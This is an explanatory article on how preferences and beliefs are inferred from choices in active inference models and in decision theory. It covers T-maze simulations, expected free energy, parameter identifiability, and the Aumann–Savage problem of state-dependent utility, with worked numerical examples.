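# Inferring preferences from behavior in active inference, and why beliefs and preferences are hard to tell apart

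## How active inference explains a choice, and how preferences are inferred from it

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action from theoretical neuroscience. It holds that an agent (a person, a rat, a computer program) has an internal probabilistic model of its surroundings and acts to bring about the observations it expects. The theory treats goals as a kind of expectation, so an agent that seeks food is one that assigns a high prior probability to finding it. Researchers call such probabilities prior preferences. Psychiatrists and neuroscientists also use the theory in reverse, inferring from a person's choices the preferences and beliefs that would have produced them. The fitted model parameters that describe an individual are called a computational phenotype.

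Inferring preferences from a choice is difficult because the choice depends on what the agent believes as well as on what it wants. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of a rat that pulls a lever because it believes food will follow and desires food. If the rat stops pulling, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether it no longer expects the food or no longer wants it.

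### A maze with four moves

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) uses a simple task in which the subject starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms holds a reward, and the side changes from trial to trial. The subject has two moves. If she enters an upper arm first, she has to stay there. She can instead go first to the lower arm, where a cue shows which side holds the reward, and use her second move to collect it.

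Her generative model is her internal account of how this little world works. It runs over hidden states, the facts that matter but that she may not see directly. Here a hidden state is her location (four possibilities) combined with the side of the reward (two), so there are eight. Four sets of numbers then describe her:

- A, the observation mapping, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. She can make seven observations: the middle, either upper arm with or without a reward, and the cue pointing left or right. The middle and the cue leave nothing to chance, whereas the correct arm pays only with a high probability.
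- B, the transition model, gives the probability of the next hidden state for each current state and action. Every move takes her where she intends, except that she cannot leave an upper arm, and no move shifts the reward.
- C holds her prior preferences over observations, in logarithms: +4 for a reward, −4 for an upper arm without one, 0 for the rest. Because these are logarithms, she treats a reward as e⁴, or about 55, times more probable than a neutral observation.
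- D holds her beliefs about the initial state. She knows that she starts in the middle and, before any cue, gives even odds to the two sides.

### Scoring a plan

A plan is a sequence of actions. Most of the active inference literature says "policy" for this, but Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, say "plan" and keep "policy" for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which is closer to its sense in reinforcement learning. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and a lower score is better:

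$$G(\text{plan}) = \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(o \mid \text{plan}) \,\|\, P(o \mid C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \text{plan})}\big[H(P(o \mid s))\big]$$

o is a future observation and s a future hidden state. Q(o | plan) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it follows the plan. The agent starts from D, or from what it has learned since, and uses B to predict future states and A to predict the observations they produce. P(o | C) is the distribution of observations it prefers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. This first term is the plan's risk. The second term is its ambiguity, which is the entropy H averaged over the states the agent expects to reach. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution, and a state is ambiguous if being in it doesn't determine what the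 agent will observe. For a plan of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

Expanding the divergence makes the role of C plainer:

$$\text{risk} = -\sum_o Q(o \mid \text{plan}) \ln P(o \mid C) \;-\; H[Q(o \mid \text{plan})]$$

The sum is the average of ln P(o | C) over the predicted observations. It plays the role of expected utility in ordinary decision theory, so Sweeney and colleagues define the utility of an observation as u(o) = ln P(o | C). These utilities are never positive, because no probability exceeds one, but this doesn't affect the choice between one-step plans, since adding a constant to every utility shifts all their scores equally. The rest of G is the ambiguity minus the entropy of the predicted observations, which equals the negative of the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. An agent that minimizes G therefore maximizes expected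 utility plus expected information gain, both measured in the same units.

Some arithmetic on the maze may help. Suppose that the correct arm pays four times in five and the wrong arm once in five, and that the subject scores one move at a time (Schwartenbeck and Friston's simulated subject scores whole plans, which makes for longer sums). She does not yet know the side, so each upper arm means even odds of +4 or −4. That averages to 0, the same as the cue and the same as staying put. On expected utility alone she would be indifferent between all four moves. The scores nevertheless differ:

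| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability at γ = 1 | Probability at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue | 4.03 | 0 | 4.03 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Enter the left arm | 4.03 | 0.50 | 4.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Enter the right arm | 4.03 | 0.50 | 4.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Stay in the middle | 4.72 | 0 | 4.72 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Going to the cue ranks first because she learns for certain which arm is right, whereas finding no reward in an arm could mean that she chose the wrong one or was just unlucky. Staying in the middle ranks last because she learns nothing there.

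The last two columns follow from the choice rule. The agent takes each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where G is the plan's score and lower is better. The parameter γ is the precision. At γ = 0 the choice is random, and as γ grows the agent chooses the plan with the lowest score more reliably. This is the softmax rule from psychology and reinforcement learning, with γ as the inverse temperature. Sweeney and colleagues also multiply by a prior that represents habit, which drops out for an agent without habits. In Schwartenbeck and Friston's scheme the subject infers her own precision from trial to trial, so a fixed γ is a simplification.

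Once she has seen the cue, the indicated arm scores 2.32, the opposite arm 7.12 and the other two locations 4.72 each. At γ = 1 she enters the indicated arm with probability 0.84, and at γ = 4 she almost always enters it.

### From choices back to parameters

A researcher who has only the subject's choices needs two models, one inside the other. The subject's model takes cues and rewards as its data, and the researcher's model takes the subject's choices. The researcher's model has to contain the subject's, because the probability of a choice depends on what a subject with given beliefs and preferences would do. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, call this approach meta-Bayesian because the researcher makes a Bayesian inference about the subject's Bayesian inference.

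The formula is Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta \mid y, m) = \frac{P(y \mid \theta, m)\,P(\theta \mid m)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where y is the sequence of choices, θ the subject's unknown parameters (say C and γ) and m the model that the researcher assumes. The likelihood, P(y | θ, m), comes straight from the choice rule. Take a subject who visits the cue and then enters the indicated arm. At γ = 1 the probability of this is 0.37 × 0.84, or 0.31; at γ = 4 it is 0.75. One such trial therefore favors the higher precision by a factor of about 2.4, and ten in a row by a factor of about 7,000. The term P(θ | m) is the researcher's own prior, a judgment made before the experiment about which parameter values are plausible. It is easy to confuse with the subject's priors, which are among the things the researcher is trying to estimate.

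The inferred preferences depend on the assumed model, m. Schwartenbeck and Friston think the hardest part in practice is defining the hidden states. Fitting the model will produce parameter estimates even if the subject represents the task differently from the researcher.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values is compatible with unlimited data of the kind observed. If a model is not identifiable, more trials of the same kind cannot determine all its parameters. This is different from having too little data, where an estimate that is vague after ten trials may become precise after a thousand.

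In the maze, for example, let c be the strength of the preference, so that a reward is worth +c and an empty arm −c. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate both c and γ but has kept only the moves that subjects made after seeing the cue. The odds of choosing the indicated arm over the opposite arm are exp(1.2γc), which depend only on the product of c and γ, and the same is true of the other moves available at that point. A subject with c = 4 and γ = 1 therefore behaves exactly like a subject with c = 2 and γ = 2 on these moves, and no number of trials would separate them. The opening moves do separate them, because the expected utilities cancel there. For a subject who scores one move at a time, the odds of choosing the cue over an arm are then about exp(0.5γ), whatever the value of c. A researcher who has both kinds of move but only six trials should therefore collect more trials, but one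 who has only the later moves needs a different kind of data.

In a toy example from Daunizeau and colleagues, subjects must estimate the mean of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. A subject who stops early may have started with a confident belief about the mean, or may simply have a strong preference for taking fewer samples. A researcher can't tell which from the number of samples alone. The subject's reported estimate helps, since a confident prior belief pulls the estimate away from the data. Daunizeau and colleagues show that the researcher's uncertainty about both parameters shrinks as the signals get stronger, and they conclude that identifiability depends on the design of the experiment as much as on the form of the model. Researchers can check identifiability before testing anybody by simulating subjects, fitting the model to the simulated data, and seeing whether the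 estimates of two parameters rise and fall together.

They also point out that the researcher's priors can yield a unique answer where the data alone would not. This is often useful, but if two explanations predict the same behavior, any reason to favor one comes from the researcher's priors, and more data of the same kind will never correct that choice.

### Are priors all there is to find?

Statisticians have long known that beliefs and preferences trade off in this way. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Under the complete class theorem, any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. Daunizeau and colleagues add that the pair is never unique, which is unsurprising because an expected cost multiplies probabilities by costs. *What is value*, a paper that compares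 active inference with optimal control theory, more cautiously calls the pair "not necessarily unique" and proposes a solution. Active inference replaces the cost function with further prior beliefs. The agent believes that it will avoid costly states as it moves through the world, and its actions make this belief true.

This resolves the duality only in name, by classing the preferences in C as priors. Schwartenbeck and Friston conclude that "the only things one can infer about a subject are their prior beliefs", because if everybody updates by Bayes' rule and chooses by expected free energy, two subjects who receive the same observations can differ only in their priors. *Computational psychiatry*, a review, uses the complete class theorem to argue that a patient's prior beliefs fully characterize the patient. It also concedes that the theorem could be read as a license for Bayesian just-so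 stories. That worry seems right, because the theorem guarantees that some priors will fit the behavior, which is no evidence that the patient holds them. Learning that a rat's behavior comes from its priors also doesn't tell us whether the rat no longer wants food or no longer expects the lever to deliver it.

"Prior" refers to two things that play different roles in the formula for G. The transition model B helps produce the prediction Q(o | plan), which changes from plan to plan. The preferences C appear only in P(o | C), the fixed distribution that the agent compares each prediction with. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) lists the preference distribution and the generative model as separate items in its definition of an agent.

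Because beliefs and preferences play different roles in the model, explaining a choice by one can lead to different predictions than explaining it by the other. For example, a subject in the maze might never move to the left arm, even when the cue points there. She may dislike what she finds on the left (C has separate entries for rewards on the two sides), or she may wrongly believe that the left passage is blocked and the move will leave her where she is, a belief encoded in B. While the maze stays the same, both explanations can predict that she keeps away. If a second door to the left arm were opened, she should start using it if she had avoided the arm because of her belief about the passage, but ignore it if she dislikes what is there.

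Some proponents of predictive theories of the brain, quoted by Yon and colleagues, see no essential difference between beliefs and desires. Yon and colleagues object that a single state cannot represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues that the distinction is unnecessary and derives desire from a hierarchy of inferences. This dispute matters less for fitting choices, because the discrete model, with its A, B, C and D, represents beliefs and preferences separately, whether or not the brain does.

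A more serious problem is that the reply shows only that behavior might differ, and only if someone changes the circumstances and watches. Beliefs and preferences also don't stay independent in an agent that learns, because what the agent wants affects where it goes, and so what it comes to believe. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four simulated agents with different preference distributions in a grid world. The agents whose preferences included intermediate goals on the way to the final one performed best overall but learned less about the transitions of their environment.

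Many studies settle this question by assumption. Schwartenbeck and Friston recommend using A and B to describe the task and C to describe the subject, which in effect assumes that every subject has correct beliefs about the maze. A subject who distrusts the cue, and so follows it less often, will then appear to care less about the reward or to choose less consistently.

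## A bet on an operation: why choices alone do not separate probability from value

In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to the statistician Leonard Savage about a man whose wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer offers the man bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. Savage's classic theory, published in 1954, shows how to derive a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer. The *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* became public in 1987 along with Savage's reply, and decision theorists still argue about the case.

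In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) calls the man Mr. Smith and makes him a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has good reason to want his opinion. She asks a decision theorist to find it out by letting him bet on whether the operation will succeed or fail. He might bet on success because he thinks she will probably live. But he might also do so because money would mean less to him if she died, so a bet on failure would pay out when he had little use for the money.

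Savage thought that this description got the consequences wrong, because Mr. Smith stands to win either "$50 and she lived" or "$50 and she died" rather than just $50, and these are different things to want. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory needs preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, so the new description brings in absurd options, such as one that delivers "$50 and she lived" even if the operation fails. Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but wrote in the correspondence that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*).

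### Two husbands who make the same bets

Economists say that utility is state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which state of the world obtains. Let p(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s, and u(x, s) the utility of x dollars in that state. A bet f pays f(s) dollars in state s, and its expected utility is

$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s), s)$$

Now choose a positive factor a(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide the state's utilities by it:

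$$\sum_s \big[a(s)\,p(s)\big]\,\frac{u(f(s), s)}{a(s)} = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s), s)$$

The factors cancel, so every bet keeps its expected utility. The only restriction is that the new probabilities must add up to one. If they don't, we can divide them all by their total. This multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number, so the same bet still has the highest expected utility.

Take two husbands. The confident one gives his wife a 0.9 chance of survival, and a dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.1 if she dies. The doubtful one gives his wife a 0.5 chance, and for him the values are 1.8 and 0.02. (The factors that turn the confident husband into the doubtful one are 5/9 for survival and 5 for death.)

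| Husband | Probability that she lives | Value of $1 if she lives | Value of $1 if she dies | Expected value of $1 paid only if she lives | Expected value of $1 paid only if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Doubtful | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

Every bet on the operation is a combination of dollars paid if she lives and dollars paid if she dies, so the last two columns determine which bets each husband would accept. Both would give up as much as $90 payable on her death for $1 payable on her survival, so no number of these bets would distinguish them.

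Calibrating the husbands against a coin whose odds everybody knows doesn't reveal their probabilities. Suppose the theorist looks for a biased coin that each man would as soon bet on as on his wife's survival. A dollar won on the coin might arrive whether she lives or dies, so if the coin lands heads with probability h, a dollar on heads is worth 0.91h to both men. Both are indifferent at h = 0.9/0.91, and the theorist would conclude that each thinks his wife has a 98.9 percent chance of surviving, which is wrong in both cases.

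Each man's bets depend on the probability of each state multiplied by how useful money is to him in that state. They don't show how much he wants his wife to live. No bet affects the operation, so adding a constant to all the utilities in one state changes the expected utility of every bet by the same amount, and his choices stay the same.

### What Savage's assumption does

If a prize has the same utility in every state, the factors a(s) must all be equal, since unequal factors would make its utility differ between states. Equal factors must all be 1, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. Assuming state-independent utility therefore makes the probability unique.

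Savage supported this with two of his postulates, which put testable conditions on preferences. The first requires that a person who prefers one consequence to another does so in every state that affects their choices. The second requires that the size of the prize not change which event a person would rather bet on.

Baccelli gives an example of a husband who would break the condition about the size of the prize. He thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, but he would be more cautious as a widower, so he values x dollars at x if she lives and at √x if she dies. Suppose he can choose between a prize paid if she dies and the same prize paid on an event that has a 10 percent chance and can occur only if she lives. For $100 he prefers the 10 percent event, which has an expected utility of 10, compared with 5 for the bet on her death. For $9 he prefers to bet on her death, by 1.5 to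 0.9. A theorist who sees this reversal knows that Savage's method doesn't apply. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, get the same kind of reversal from a buyer of life insurance who is more averse to risk if he dies.

The confident and doubtful husbands produce no reversals. Each values money in proportion to its amount in both states, so both satisfy all of Savage's postulates. A state-independent utility function, together with a survival probability of 0.989, therefore fits their bets, but neither man has that utility function. Any other survival probability strictly between zero and one fits equally well once the utilities are rescaled, as Tsakas pointed out in *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of his paper. So the postulates guarantee that a state-independent interpretation exists, but preferring it to the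 others is a convention.

Baccelli imagines an extreme case in which you ask a local expert about an election in a remote country. She expects a certain candidate to win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterward. She therefore sees no point in betting on him, whatever the odds. Under Savage's convention, her refusal to bet counts as certainty that he will lose, even though she expects him to win.

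The rival pairs of probability and utility all predict the same bets, so some theorists reply that the differences between them don't matter. This is fair if the aim is to predict bets, but Mrs. Smith wants to know whether to have the operation, and her husband's bets interest her only as evidence of what he thinks. In Tsakas's more ordinary case, an investor consults a real estate expert about future prices and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

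### Ramsey's coin

Frank Ramsey had worked out a method for measuring beliefs and values together in the 1920s, and it starts more cautiously than Savage's. He looks for a proposition that is ethically neutral, meaning that its truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything else. The fall of a coin is usually a good candidate. In outline, the method has three steps:

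1. Check that the person gives the proposition a probability of one half. If she prefers A to B but doesn't mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the other way round, she does.
2. Use the coin to measure values. If she is indifferent between B for certain and a toss that yields A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C in value, and further tosses fill in the rest of the scale.
3. Use the scale to measure her belief in any other proposition r. If B for certain is as good to her as "A if r, otherwise C", her probability for r is (B − C)/(A − C), with the letters standing for the measured values.

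The coin is ethically neutral for Mr. Smith, but the operation isn't. When the theorist measures Mr. Smith's belief about the operation, A has to include his wife's survival and C her death, so the scale of values must already cover both. To build such a scale, the theorist would have to offer him a toss in which heads means that she lives and tails that she dies. Tosses for money alone show how the value of money rises with the amount within each state, but not how the value of a dollar in one state compares with its value in the other. Baccelli concludes that methods of Ramsey's kind either cannot express the problem or face it too.

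### Telling the husband the odds

State-independence is hard to accept in the economics of insurance, even as a convention. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, point to insurance for life, health and heirlooms, where the value of money plainly depends on what has happened. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, sought to derive both probabilities and utilities in such cases. They supplemented a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution, and required the two sets to be consistent.

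The two husbands show why this helps. Ask each to suppose that his wife's chances are even, and to trade again. The confident husband will now give up only $10 payable on her death for $1 payable on her survival, because a dollar is worth ten times as much to him if she lives. The doubtful husband already thought that the chances were even, so he still gives up $90. In general,

$$\text{actual rate of exchange} = \text{odds of survival} \times \frac{\text{value of a dollar if she lives}}{\text{value of a dollar if she dies}}$$

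and at even odds the rate is just the ratio of the values. Dividing the actual rate by the rate at even odds leaves the odds that the man really believes. For the confident husband this gives 90/10, or nine to one, and for the doubtful husband 90/90, or one to one.

Ordinary evidence would not have separated the two husbands. Suppose the hospital reports a good scan, of a kind twice as likely in patients who survive. Under Bayes' rule both men double their odds, both rates of exchange rise from $90 to $180, and the husbands remain indistinguishable. Karni and Schmeidler pointed out in 1991 that, in general, if two pairs of probability and utility fit the same preferences, they still do after Bayesian updating on the same event. Evidence multiplies both husbands' odds by the same factor, but the instruction to assume even odds changes the confident husband's odds a lot and leaves the doubtful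 husband's unchanged.

The method relies on the husband putting aside his own opinion. If he still half believes it, the division gives the wrong answer. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, also find that the 1983 theory depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, and so does not guarantee a unique result. They argue that a system Karni and Schmeidler had designed does guarantee one.

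That system also requires a person to rank lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state, with a stated probability for each pair. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. If the forecast is a 15 percent chance of rain, going to the stadium is a lottery with a 15 percent chance of "stadium, rain" and an 85 percent chance of "stadium, dry". Because the probabilities are known, rankings of such lotteries reveal the utilities u(x, s), whereas rankings of ordinary bets reveal only the products p(s)u(x, s). If the two rankings agree within each state, then, apart from additive constants, the products equal the utilities multiplied by one factor per state. These factors, scaled to add up to one, are the probabilities. They are unique provided that in every state the person prefers some prize to another. If no sum of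 money would matter to a husband after his wife's death, his probabilities remain undetermined.

The fan also has to rank sitting in the stadium in the rain against watching at home while the sun shines, and nobody can offer him that choice. Karni and Schmeidler admit that a real situation of this kind is hard to imagine, but note that people sometimes choose between probabilities. A traveler who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her own chances of survival, and so reveals a preference between two such lotteries. Baccelli considers this incomplete, because a person acts on the beliefs she has and never chooses which beliefs to act on. He concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

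### Betting on something the person has no stake in

Tsakas still uses ordinary bets but changes what they are about. In his version of the story, a man has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease that has paralyzed him, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. He joins a drug trial, and she knows that he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received. The researcher can therefore offer her some bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't.

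Suppose, to have a number, that she thinks the drug would raise his chances to 30 percent. Her bets will then show that she gives the placebo a probability of 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he remains paralyzed. Let r be her overall probability of recovery within the trial. Since the placebo has a known probability of one half,

$$0.25\,r + 0.5625\,(1 - r) = 0.5$$

and r is 0.2. Her probability of recovery given the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2/0.5, or 0.1, which is also her belief about her husband without any trial. The rescaling that made the confident and doubtful husbands look alike fails here, because it would change the overall probability of the placebo, and the trial has fixed that.

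If no trial is under way, Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted recovery and that there is a 50 percent chance that this doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise. She then bets on whether he is a charlatan. The method still assumes that she has no stake in the treatment or the doctor once she knows the outcome, which no bet can test. A drug with lasting side effects would violate this assumption. But the researcher can pick a question for which it is believable, and this seems a real improvement on assuming that a wife values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

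### The same trade-off in active inference

We can model Mr. Smith as an active inference agent whose observations each combine the result of his bet with the fate of his wife. C then has a separate entry for each combination, much as Savage proposed. A bet on survival and a bet on death leave him equally uncertain about what he will observe, so the entropy terms in their expected free energies cancel, leaving only the expected log preference. We take the value of the money to each husband, if his wife lives and if she dies, as the amount by which winning exceeds losing in C. With the precision γ at 1, the log-odds of betting on survival are 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 for the confident husband and 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.02 for the doubtful one. Both equal 0.89, so each man bets on survival 71 percent of the time.

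The entropy terms no longer cancel when one of the options is safe. Consider an agent that can take a safe option or pull a risky arm. The arm is either good, in which case it wins, or bad, in which case it loses, and the agent believes that it is good with probability q. In C a win has the log preference c, while a loss and the safe option both have 0. Whether the arm is good is a hidden state that fully determines the observation, so the ambiguity is zero. With γ still at 1, the log-odds of pulling the arm are

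$$\ln\frac{P(\text{arm})}{P(\text{safe})} = G(\text{safe}) - G(\text{arm}) = H(q) + qc, \qquad H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The term qc is the expected utility of the arm. H(q) is the information that the agent expects to gain, since pulling the arm will tell it whether the arm is good. An optimist with a weak preference for winning and a pessimist with a strong one can have the same log-odds:

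| Agent | Believed q | Log preference c | H(q) + qc | Pulls the arm | Pulls the arm if told that q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.5 | 2 | 1.69 | 84% | 84% |
| Pessimist | 0.25 | 4.52 | 1.69 | 84% | 95% |

The last column applies the economists' test. The experimenter tells both agents that a fair coin decided whether the arm is good, and they believe it. The optimist has no reason to change, but the pessimist's log-odds rise to 0.69 + 2.26 = 2.95. Once q is known, we can infer c from how often an agent pulls the arm. We can then use c to infer the agent's earlier belief from how often it pulled the arm before the announcement.

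A signal that is twice as likely when the arm is good would also separate these agents, but less sharply. The optimist would pull the arm 88 percent of the time and the pessimist 92 percent. This doesn't contradict Karni and Schmeidler, whose result concerns which option a person prefers. Under the softmax rule, choice frequencies depend on the size of the difference between the options, which the rescaling doesn't preserve once the agents have updated. But the comparison is only useful if the researcher knows γ, which sets how differences turn into frequencies.

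If γ is unknown, an experimenter can recover it by announcing two different odds to the agent. The log-odds of pulling the arm are γc when a win is guaranteed and γ(ln 2 + c/2) when the odds are even. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves γ ln 2. Even when c and γ are known, the same choice frequency may fit two beliefs. An agent with c = 2 and γ = 1 pulls the arm 88 percent of the time if it is certain to win, and just as often if it gives the arm a 69 percent chance of being good, because the information it would gain offsets the lower expected utility.

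All of this changes if the uncertainty lies in A, the observation mapping, instead of in the hidden state. Suppose that the arm has no hidden quality and simply pays out at random with probability q, like a roulette wheel. The agent's predicted observations are as uncertain as before, so the risk still contains −H(q). But now even complete knowledge of the state would leave the observation uncertain, which makes the ambiguity H(q). Up to a constant that the safe option shares,

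$$G(\text{arm}) = \underbrace{-qc - H(q)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{ambiguity}} = -qc$$

The log-odds of pulling the arm are γqc, so, as with the husbands, halving q and doubling c leaves the choices unchanged. With γ at 1, an agent with q = 0.5 and c = 2 pulls the arm 73 percent of the time, and so does an agent with q = 0.25 and c = 4. If the second agent is told that the arm pays half the time, it pulls the arm 88 percent of the time. If γ is unknown, no announcement can separate it from c, because the two always appear as a product. We can still recover the agent's original q by dividing the log-odds before the announcement by the log-odds after it and multiplying the result by 0.5.

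The researcher therefore has to know which kind of uncertainty the agent has. For example, if the researcher knows that q is 0.5 for the optimist in the table but wrongly places the uncertainty in A, they will infer a c of about 3.4 instead of 2 to explain the 84 percent. They will have mistaken the agent's interest in learning about the arm for a stronger desire to win.

The test also depends on the agent believing the probability it is told. If the pessimist moves only halfway to the stated probability, from 0.25 to 0.375, it will pull the arm 91 percent of the time. A researcher who assumes full belief will then estimate c as 3.3 when it is 4.52, and the original q as 0.32 when it was 0.25. Schwartenbeck and Friston's advice to let only C describe the subject carries the same risk. With sequences of decisions, the subject would also have to accept the experimenter's account of the transitions.

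## A simulated maze: estimating preferences and precision when beliefs are given

The simplest way to deal with a subject's beliefs is to assume they are correct. Schwartenbeck and Friston do this in the T-maze described earlier, a task that *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls a canonical benchmark for information-seeking. Their subject is simulated, so they know which preferences and precision produced the choices and can check whether fitting the model recovers them. They wrote the example as a tutorial for psychiatric researchers, who would fit the same kind of model to patients.

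### The simulated subject

The subject has the log preferences given earlier (+4 for a reward, −4 for an empty arm, 0 for the rest). She completes 128 trials, with the reward on a randomly chosen side in each. She does not learn from one trial to the next or form habits.

She does infer her own precision, γ. Her prior belief about it is a gamma distribution with a shape parameter α, a rate parameter β and a mean of α/β. Schwartenbeck and Friston set both parameters to 2, so she starts out expecting a precision of 1. A higher β means she expects to choose less consistently. They call β a hyperprior because it is part of her prior belief about precision, which itself shapes her beliefs about what to do.

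*Active Inference Tutorial Scripts* (Smith, Friston and Whyte) includes a small program that shows how precision changes. The subject starts with five plans, one clearly better than the other four, and a precision of 1. A new observation then makes three of the worse plans very improbable. This shifts her probabilities toward the best plan, and her precision rises to about 1.24. If the observation had favored the worse plans, her precision would have fallen.

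### Fitting the model

The researcher now treats β and the strength of the preferences as unknown, and estimates them from the choices. The software is SPM, a free package best known for analyzing brain scans. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose candidate values for the two unknowns.
2. Run the model through the experiment with these values, giving it the observations that the subject received, and note the probability it assigns to each action she took.
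3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities, and subtract a penalty for candidate values that lie far from the researcher's prior.
4. Change the values in the direction that improves the total, and repeat until it stops improving.

The quantity that the software increases is an approximation to the log evidence, ln P(y | m), which measures how well the model predicts the choices once we average over its parameters. Computing this average exactly is usually impossible. The software therefore uses a simpler distribution q(θ) in place of the true posterior, and relies on the identity

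$$\ln P(y \mid m) = F + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta) \,\|\, P(\theta \mid y, m)\big]$$

F is the negative variational free energy. The divergence is never negative, so F is never greater than the log evidence, and raising F by adjusting q brings q closer to the true posterior. The routine *spm_nlsi_Newton.m* raises F using Newton's method, which uses the curvature of F as well as its slope. In the tutorial, it converged at the 13th iteration.

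The two estimated numbers are logarithms of scaling factors, one for β and one for the preferences in C. The researcher therefore takes the pattern of the preferences as given and estimates only their strength. From this fit, the researcher could learn that a subject cares half as much about rewards as expected, but not that she prefers rewards on the left.

For both numbers, the researcher's prior has a mean of 0, which leaves the starting value unchanged, and a variance of 1/16. These priors are tighter than Schwartenbeck and Friston suggest when they call them fairly uninformative. A variance of 1/16 is a standard deviation of 1/4, so about 95 percent of the prior probability lies between 0.61 and 1.63 times the starting value. A subject whose preferences are twice as strong as the starting value is almost three standard deviations from the mean. Smith and colleagues use a variance of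 1/4 in their version of the program, which puts the same subject about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean.

Such priors pull the estimates toward the prior mean. This effect, called shrinkage, prevents overfitting to noise in a short experiment. In the tutorial, shrinkage left the estimates closer to the prior mean than the true values were.

### Does the fit return the right values?

Simulating choices from known parameters and then estimating those parameters from the choices is a parameter recovery test. Schwartenbeck and Friston also repeated the test with different numbers of trials, to see how many are needed to estimate β precisely enough. Researchers usually run this test before fitting people's choices, because there is no reason to trust a fit that fails on simulated ones. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, for example, the researchers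 simulated 100 trials with one participant's estimated parameters and checked that they could recover them.

Recovery can fail even when the researcher knows that one of the candidate models is correct. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), researchers simulated 23 datasets from each of several models and tested which model fitted each dataset best. Simpler versions of the fullest active inference model often fitted its simulated data better than it did. The researchers think this happened because the full model contained all the learning rules of the simpler versions, which made its behavior hard to tell from theirs.

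Schwartenbeck and Friston next simulated a clinical study with eight "patients" and eight "controls". The mean hyperprior on precision differed by one quarter between the groups, and subjects within each group varied with a standard deviation of 0.135. They fitted each subject separately and found a clear difference between the groups in the estimates of β (t = 6.627, p < 0.001).

The t value is larger than expected from these numbers. With a difference of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.135, two groups of eight would typically give a t of about 4, even if the fit recovered every β perfectly. A difference of 0.5 would give nearly 8. The analysis may have labelled the groups +1 and −1, so that an effect of 0.25 per unit puts them 0.5 apart. According to the paper, the effect was made large by design, so the result does not show how well the method would detect a subtle difference between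 real patients and controls.

They also compared statistical models with and without a group difference. Unlike a t test, this comparison can provide evidence that two groups are the same. When they repeated the simulation with identical groups, the model with no group effects received a posterior probability of about 0.7, and the models with a group difference received less than 0.1.

The last step was to classify the subjects. For each subject, the program estimated from the other fifteen how β relates to group membership, then predicted that subject's group. The predictions matched the true groups closely, and the posterior probabilities were conclusive for every subject.

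The two groups also differed in how much reward they collected, so a researcher might have told them apart without any model. The model adds an explanation by tracing the difference in winnings to a difference in β. Schwartenbeck and Friston emphasize this because many hidden causes can usually produce the same observed difference. But they had already excluded most of those causes. They fixed A and B at the values that generated the data, which ruled out the possibility that patients won less because they misunderstood the maze. The recovery test shows that 128 choices can contain enough information to estimate β and the strength of C when everything else in the model is right. The test assumes the division between belief and preference, so it cannot show whether that division is correct.

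### Precision against strength of preference

Even when a subject's beliefs are correct, one who follows the cue reliably might want the reward a lot or simply choose consistently. Schwartenbeck and Friston say that precision and preferences control distinct aspects of behavior and that researchers can estimate both fairly efficiently, but this is true only if the task gives the subject something to find out.

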